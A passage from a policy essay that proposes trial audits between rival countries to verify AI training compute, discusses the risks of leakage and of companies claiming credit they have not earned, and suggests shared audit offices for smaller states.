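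The **reciprocal audit between rivals** could copy the Joint Verification Experiment by starting with something that both sides know will happen. Each country would carry out a small training run for the purpose, with published code and data, and the other would try to measure it. On 100 chips of the speed assumed earlier, a run of one day at 40% use would come to:

100 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations

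The training run would use 2,400 chip-hours, worth about $7,200 at $3 each. Auditors would estimate the total from training logs, electricity readings and repeated segments of the run, and compare their estimates with the host's record. The American run could use Nvidia chips and the Chinese run Huawei chips, so neither side would need to export chips. A disagreement of 30% would show which method needed work, and with no treaty yet in place, nobody could take it for evidence of cheating on one.

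If the measurements agreed, each side could audit one narrow claim about a retired model, such as whether its developer ran a stated safety test before release. The host would know from the friendly audit roughly what else the auditors were likely to learn. Success would justify negotiating a binding agreement, but it would not show that auditors could find an undeclared data centre, because they would not have looked for one in the trial.

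### Objections to trials

The most serious objection is that a trial could give a rival intelligence without giving anyone real assurance. Asia Society expects worries about access, verification and security to trouble any bilateral discussion of AI safety. Using published code and retired models would keep current methods hidden, but visiting auditors would still learn how the host runs an audit. They could see how quickly it freezes records, which requests make its staff nervous and which systems its escorts do not understand. This would help a government that planned to cheat later.

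Some of this leakage is unavoidable, but a host can limit it by carrying out the first three steps without the rival and running the fourth at a separate site with its own computers. The host also learns the same kind of information about the rival. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how likely an agreement is, and a government that has ruled one out would have good reason to stop after the friendly audit.

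A trial may also entrench weak standards, because officials tend to build a permanent system out of whatever they have already tested. Critics of the Joint Verification Experiment complained that arguments about measurement were delaying talks on a complete ban. The treaty it helped bring into force still allowed explosions about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. But states finished negotiating a complete test ban in 1996, so the weaker treaty did not block a stronger one for long, although the complete ban has never come into force.

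The risk is greater with the accord, because the companies will write the standards. Outsiders cannot judge those standards against the government's testing framework, because the government has not published it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before officials briefed them. A trial's rules should therefore expire after a year, and its organisers should set the pass marks before they see any results. They should also list what the trial left out, so that nobody can later describe a test of three systems as a test of the whole company.

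Companies could also use trials to claim unearned credit. A developer that chose its auditor, the subject and the records could announce that it had "passed an international audit". The accord makes this easier because, without published reports, the public has to rely on companies' accounts of their audits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting does not replace outside verification, and a company's summary of its own audit is close to self-reporting.

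Before a trial starts, the participants should agree on the wording of a public statement. The statement could name the question, the systems examined and the number of requests that the company refused, while the company could be limited to saying that it took part. If the host then published how many planted faults the auditors missed, readers could judge the trial's value. Some developers would refuse these terms, which would be a loss, but a host body would learn very little from a trial that existed only to produce good publicity.

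Governments can claim unearned credit too. A minister might point to a successful exercise as a reason not to pass a law. The paper exercise makes that harder if its report lists each order officials would have no legal power to give.

### Countries without frontier developers

Countries without frontier developers could share a host office to carry out their duties under a global agreement. If six countries each staffed their own duty desk, they would need about 33 people in total. A shared desk would need 5.5, or about 12 with a full-time contact in each capital.

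Six small independent states in the eastern Caribbean already share one civil aviation authority. Sharing also means that the authority's failures affect every member. In 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration judged that the authority fell short of international standards, and the lower rating applied to all six states.

A shared AI office would have the same weakness, and it would need legal powers in every member country. A duty officer in one country cannot order a data centre in another to freeze its records unless the second country's law allows it. The members could pass identical statutes, or each could keep an official on call to sign whatever order the shared office drafts. The second arrangement is quicker to set up, but the office would have to telephone that official at the most urgent point in an audit.

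These countries could also supply auditors. An inspectorate would need them most for challenge inspections, if the agreement barred inspectors from the accusing and accused countries. Canada, Japan, Singapore and Kenya belong to the institutes' network, and their staff have some practice running the same tests as their colleagues abroad. If ten countries each trained two auditors, the inspectorate would have 20, enough for three teams of six.

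The training would have to involve real developers, because staff who have only tested models over the internet won't know how to question an engineer or read an internal log. Friendly audits could reserve a place or two for these trainees. A developer might object to an auditor whose country has no AI companies of its own at risk, but that auditor would also have no company at home to pass the developer's secrets to.

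Countries that supply auditors will want something in exchange, and could ask for votes on the inspectorate's council, copies of final reports and help with their own data centres. The inspectorate should pay the auditors' salaries while they are on loan, since a small country that trains an AI engineer may otherwise lose them to a developer within a year.
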